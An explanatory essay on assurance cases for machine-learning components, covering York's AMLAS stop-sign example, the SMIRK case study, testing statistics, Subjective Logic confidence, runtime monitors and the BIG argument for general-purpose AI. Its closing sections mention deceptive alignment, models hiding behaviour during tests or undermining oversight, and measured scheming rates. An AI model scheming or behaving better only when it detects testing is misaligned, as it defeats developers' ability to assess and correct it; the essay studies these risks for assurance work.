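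They also say that anyone who proposes a new method should explain how it is supposed to work and how to evaluate it, and that an example used merely as an illustration "has explanatory value, but no external validity". Hawkins helped to write that sentence, and his infusion pump example is such an illustration. He acknowledges this in his 2025 paper, which leaves validation to further work on more complex examples and with independent developers.

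A small experiment could test Hawkins's answer to confirmation bias without waiting for accidents. Researchers could give two groups of engineers the same pump design and the same hazard log, with several entries secretly removed. One group would follow Hawkins's method, and the other would spend the same time on an ordinary hazard review. If the first group did not find more of the missing hazards, the method would have failed at its main purpose.

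York's critics have no comparable evidence for their own side. Graydon and Holloway point out in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that people know little about whether standards for safety-critical software work, or even what "work" means. Rae still objected when Habli and colleagues wrote that weak evidence does not mean safety cases lack value, because he thought researchers should not assume a practice has value until someone has shown it.

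In the podcast Rae also described York's position as "a bit of a conflict of interest", because the research group depends on the existence of safety cases and helped to persuade people to use them. He thought this applied less to the three authors, whom he called the most consistently sceptical members of the group. Rae said the Health and Safety Executive holds a huge collection of safety cases for hazardous sites, together with their review, audit, inspection and incident histories, but he thinks it does not want to discover that it has been wasting people's time and money. If the regulator opened the files, researchers could check whether sites whose safety cases dealt seriously with challenges later had fewer incidents, though they would have to allow for the fact that well-run sites are likely to do both.

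## Can a safety argument for a learned component be complete?

Engineers use learned components for tasks that nobody can specify in detail. Representative data typically take the place of a detailed specification, as Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. Without a specification, nobody can check that the safety requirements cover everything that matters. Testing cannot solve this problem, because one frame of high-definition video contains over six million values and tests cover only a tiny part of the inputs a component may receive. Burton and Herd (2023) reported "significant debate" about whether a convincing safety argument is possible at all for functions such as detecting obstacles with a car's cameras. Simon Burton now works at York, so the doubt is not limited to outside critics.

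The critics are right that a safety argument for a learned component cannot be complete in the sense of covering every case, and York's researchers agree. Paterson and colleagues accept that developers cannot supply every possible input to a road-sign detector. The two sides still dispute whether an incomplete argument can be good enough, and how anyone would know. Assurance uncertainty is the lack of knowledge about whether a safety argument is complete and valid. A component may be safe even when assurance uncertainty is high, but a regulator would have no good reason to approve it.

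### Where current practice falls short

York researchers judge software safety by their own "4+1" principles. Four set requirements for the software, and the fifth sets how confident its developers must be. In 2026 Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, of York, found that current practice with machine learning does not meet these principles. A learned component makes each of them harder to meet.

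| Principle | Difficulty with a learned component |
|---|---|
| 1. Safety requirements address the software's contribution to hazards. | Developers must turn a judgement that drivers make without thinking into something measurable. |
| 2. The requirements keep their intent as engineers break them down. | The breakdown ends in a metric and a data set, and either can lose the intent. |
| 3. The software satisfies the requirements. | Tests only sample the possible inputs, and formal proof does not yet work for many large networks. |
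| 4. Engineers find and control hazardous behaviour that the design introduces. | A reviewer cannot read through the network's rules and find the faulty one. |
| +1. Confidence is in proportion to the risk. | Engineers have not agreed how much evidence is enough. |

If a component fails the principles, its developers cannot yet justify calling it safe to the standard York expects of ordinary software, though the component may still be safe.

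### How AMLAS builds the argument

York's main answer is AMLAS, a six-stage method that engineers follow while they develop the component. Each stage produces one part of a GSN argument and the evidence for it. Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with a detector for stop signs.

The first stage sets the scope. A missed sign could send the car into a junction at speed, and a false detection could cause a rear-end collision. The engineers therefore require the detector to find any stop sign on the car's path in 95 per cent of frames when the sign is within 80 metres, to report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1 per cent of frames, and to place a sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The top claim is that the detector meets these requirements. This claim rests on a stated assumption that the wider safety process has identified the right requirements, so the argument will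 not cover any hazard that the earlier analysis missed.

In the second stage, the engineers translate the requirements into terms that suit machine learning. They ask for a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines missed signs, false alarms and errors of position. The evidence is expert review or simulation. The original intent can easily get lost in this translation. A detector could score above 0.90 and still miss 8 per cent of signs if nearly all its reports were correct. The original 95 per cent requirement is also ambiguous, because as an average over all frames it would permit a detector that fails to find one sign in twenty in any frame. AMLAS requires developers to justify the threshold, which ought to expose such problems, but they have to work out how to justify it themselves.

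The detector must also maintain its score in varied conditions. The example lists levels of rain, fog, glare and ambient light, and degrees to which a sign is hidden or damaged. These six features already give 1,728 combinations, none of which includes snow. The list is only an illustration, but a real one would also depend on what the people writing it thought to include.

The third stage deals with data, which must be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. In the example, the images come from Germany and the car will drive in Britain, so the engineers remove signs that don't apply on British roads. They find too few images of heavy rain and add synthetic ones. The evidence is a set of checks on the data and a report justifying their data requirements. The fourth stage covers training. Its evidence is a log of why the developers chose this kind of model and these settings, and the results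 of their internal tests.

In the fifth stage, engineers test the model on images the developers kept out of its training, with extra weight on difficult cases. They might add simulated fog until the detector fails, then argue that real fog will not get that thick. They can sometimes prove mathematically that small changes to an image will not change the model's answer, but only for the images tested. In the final stage, deployment, the car's computer may need a compressed version of the model, so the engineers repeat the tests on that version. They also plan how to monitor the model in use.

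AMLAS usefully breaks a general doubt about completeness into claims that a reviewer can dispute one at a time, but it doesn't remove the doubt. Paterson and colleagues describe how to define precise metrics for safety requirements, how to justify data requirements from a safety perspective, and how to monitor whether the evidence remains valid as open questions.

There is some evidence that the method can change a design. Habli and colleagues' 2025 paper on the BIG argument describes a system that learned to recommend drugs for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sudden changes in the dose of one drug, a vasopressor, can harm a patient. The first version recommended a large change in 35 per cent of cases, against 3 per cent for clinicians. Guided by AMLAS, the researchers added a penalty for such changes during training, and the figure fell to 8 per cent. Nothing comparable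 happened to the pump in Hawkins's example. However, 8 per cent is still well above the clinicians' rate, and the researchers measured recommendations on past cases, not harm to patients.

### An independent attempt

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), a team in Sweden, report a full application of AMLAS in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They believed it was the first comprehensive use of the method by people who had not designed it. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians and runs in a simulator. The team published the software and its complete safety case, so anyone can check the reasoning.

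They deliberately restricted SMIRK to a minimal set of driving conditions. Even so, the safety case was large, with the 34 items of evidence and documentation that AMLAS calls for. They concluded that the evidence for the learned component was sufficient, but reported three difficulties:

- Synthetic data limited the validity of the negative examples, the images that show something other than a pedestrian.
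- Measuring how well a detector works was so unintuitive that the team needed training in it.
- The formula for choosing between candidate models contained essential trade-offs, so the whole team had to agree on it.

The problem with negative examples matters most for completeness. A simulator contains only the objects somebody built for it, while a real street also has statues, posters and shop-window mannequins. Good results in the simulator are therefore weak evidence that the car would not brake for such objects. The trade-offs are a different kind of gap, because a formula that favours fewer missed pedestrians will usually accept more false alarms, and a reader who sees only the final score won't know that anyone made that choice.

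People outside York can therefore follow AMLAS from beginning to end. However, the team built SMIRK for a simulator, so its safety argument may not hold on a road.

### How far can testing go?

A developer who relied on test driving instead of these arguments would need to drive about three times the target distance without a collision to show with 95 per cent confidence that the car meets its target. Suppose the target is no more than one collision per 3.85 million kilometres. If collisions happen independently and at a constant rate, a car that exactly meets the target has a chance of e^(−D/3.85) of driving *D* million kilometres without one. For 95 per cent confidence this chance must fall to 5 per cent, so *D* is 3.85 × ln 20, or about 11.5 million kilometres. Burton and his two co-authors give 11.6 million.

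One collision during testing would raise the required distance to about 18 million kilometres. If a software update changes how the car behaves, the earlier distance no longer counts in full. The distance must also be driven on the kind of roads and in the kind of weather the car will meet later. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), who work outside York, state in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone is insufficient for assurance.

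Testing a component on stored images is much cheaper, but the images are open to doubt. In the 2026 paper's example, a component passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, or 99.5 per cent, against a target of 98 per cent. Sampling error is tiny with so many tests, and the lower end of the 95 per cent interval is about 99.4 per cent, so the component appears to meet the target.

That calculation assumes that the test set is sound. The developers check 1,000 labels and find 997 correct. They must also consider whether the images represent the conditions of use. To include such doubts, the example uses a method that Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) introduced in *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*. It relies on Subjective Logic, in which an opinion about a claim consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one.

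Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024) give the formulas in a companion paper, *A deductive approach to safety assurance*. With *r* observations for a claim and *s* against it:

- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

For the 40,000 tests, uncertainty is only 0.00005. For the 1,000 labels it is 0.002, about 40 times as large.

A claim can be true even if an assumption behind it fails, so multiplying the percentages is the wrong way to combine such opinions. The companion paper builds on the rule of total probability, which adds the chance that the assumptions hold and the claim is true to the chance that they fail and it is still true. Suppose the assumptions have a 99 per cent chance of holding, and the claim has a 99.5 per cent chance of being true if they do and 50 per cent if they don't. The rule gives 99.0 per cent (0.99 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 0.5),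 whereas multiplying the first two percentages gives 98.5. Subjective Logic applies this rule to whole opinions, so the uncertainty carries through to the conclusion.

In the 2026 example, the doubts about labels and representativeness lower the estimate from 99.5 to 98.76 per cent. The estimate is still above the target, but the lower end of the interval is now below 98 per cent, so the developers can't claim with the required confidence that the component meets the target. Another 40,000 tests of the same kind would hardly help. They would do better to check more labels or collect images from conditions they had neglected.

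Other measurements shrink in the same way. Herd and Burton warn in *Can you trust your ML metrics?* that a single score is only a partial and indirect measure of the risk. Fraunhofer, the German institute where both men did this work, gives a plain account of it in *Machine learning metrics as indicator for AI safety*. The article describes a model with a measured recall of 98 per cent, meaning it found 98 per cent of what it should have found. A cautious estimate was 96 per cent, and it fell to about 95 once the researchers also considered how well the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy.

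The method reveals doubts that a score alone would hide, but it can't make the assessment of them objective. Developers can count wrong labels, but they have to judge how well a set of images represents the world. A generous judgement could raise the lower bound back above the target, so confirmation bias can re-enter through the numbers developers choose. A reviewer should ask how much the result changes with that judgement.

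### What can the rest of the system do?

The safety argument for a component matters less if the system can tolerate the component's mistakes. SACE, York's method for the whole autonomous system, starts from the claim that the system is safe enough throughout its life, inside and outside the conditions its engineers defined. The engineers then identify hazardous scenarios and set requirements to control them. They must also justify, in a separate confidence argument, why the list is adequate.

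The engineers can also add a monitor that limits what the learned component may do. Habli and colleagues give the example of a drone whose monitor blocks unexpectedly large changes of direction. Another design switches to a conventional program when performance drops. This is a good reply to the objection because engineers can limit the effects of errors without predicting every one. The approach works less well for perception. A car has no independent record of what is in front of it, so a monitor often cannot detect the image classifier's errors.

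York's researchers also propose causal models of the environment, which show how one condition leads to another. Low sun on a wet road may cause glare, for example, and glare may hide a sign. Such a model could help engineers choose which of the 1,728 combinations to test. But a cause nobody knows about will be missing from both the model and the tests.

Engineers therefore have to keep checking after release. Paterson and colleagues want them to check the component against its requirements as it runs, and to review over time whether the requirements are still right. They cite an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer, now in clinical use, whose developers had applied AMLAS. During deployment, hazards emerged that had not been identified during design, such as a correct diagnosis with too little of the tissue marked on the map. Monitoring worked here, but the case also supports the objection,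 because the original hazard analysis was incomplete.

Some researchers are trying to update the confidence calculation. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) starts with a detector that found 2,334 cones and missed 106. It adds uncertainty to account for what isn't known about the quality of the data, then revises the confidence while the system runs. *CUBICS* (2026) estimates performance in particular situations, which is useful because a good average can conceal poor results in fog. Both approaches will need trustworthy feedback about the component's mistakes.

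### General-purpose AI

A stop-sign detector has one function, but companies release general-purpose models, such as large language models, before anyone knows all the ways people will use them. Engineers therefore cannot define the requirements or the operating environment in advance.

York proposes the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument. It joins an ethical argument, about who benefits and who bears the risk, to a SACE-based safety argument for the whole system. Arguments for the models inside the system sit below these two. Developers use AMLAS for a model with a specific purpose. For a general-purpose model, Habli and colleagues adapted a 2024 framework by Joshua Clymer and others. For each dangerous capability, developers must show either that the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk.

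This also requires a complete list, in this case of capabilities. Habli and colleagues suggest dividing the problem in two. Developers would first show, with high confidence, that a model does not hide its behaviour during tests or undermine oversight, whatever its use. They would then assess safety in the usual sense once they know where people will deploy it. The division is sensible, though the first part is at least as hard to demonstrate as anything in the stop-sign example. Habli and colleagues say that research on such arguments is at an early stage and that case studies are urgently needed.

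Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise the safety cases that other researchers have sketched for the most advanced models. They mainly object that these sketches justify releasing a finished model because tests found nothing wrong. They say an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash when tested. They also fault one published argument for citing evidence for a claim of no new cyberattack risk without explaining how the evidence supports the claim.

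The aircraft comparison is a fair description of good practice. But aircraft engineers know far more about which design decisions make a wing strong than anyone knows about how to train a safe language model. Habli and colleagues had conceded in 2025 that designing for safety is perhaps one of the hardest objectives to achieve with these models.

York's own example, which Feakins and colleagues offer as a basic illustration, is incomplete in the same way as the list of weather conditions without snow. Its top claim is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact, but the supporting argument covers just two dangers: deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Evidence that these two are controlled does not rule out others.

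They also cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced the rate of scheming (covertly pursuing other goals) from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent, and they suggest that a developer might accept the remaining risk. The doubt about whether tests are representative is stronger here than for road signs, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use.

The work that York criticises contains a partial reply. Clymer and colleagues said that they were focusing on deployment decisions, and that developers could adapt their framework to decisions about further training. Later work from the UK's AI Security Institute mentions steps during development, though Feakins and colleagues say it gives too little detail.

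Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes a more basic objection, similar to Leveson's. He thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" (they distort how people reason) and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development. York's researchers gave Leveson much the same answer. The weakness in both answers is that they describe what developers should do, while many developers start their safety cases late.
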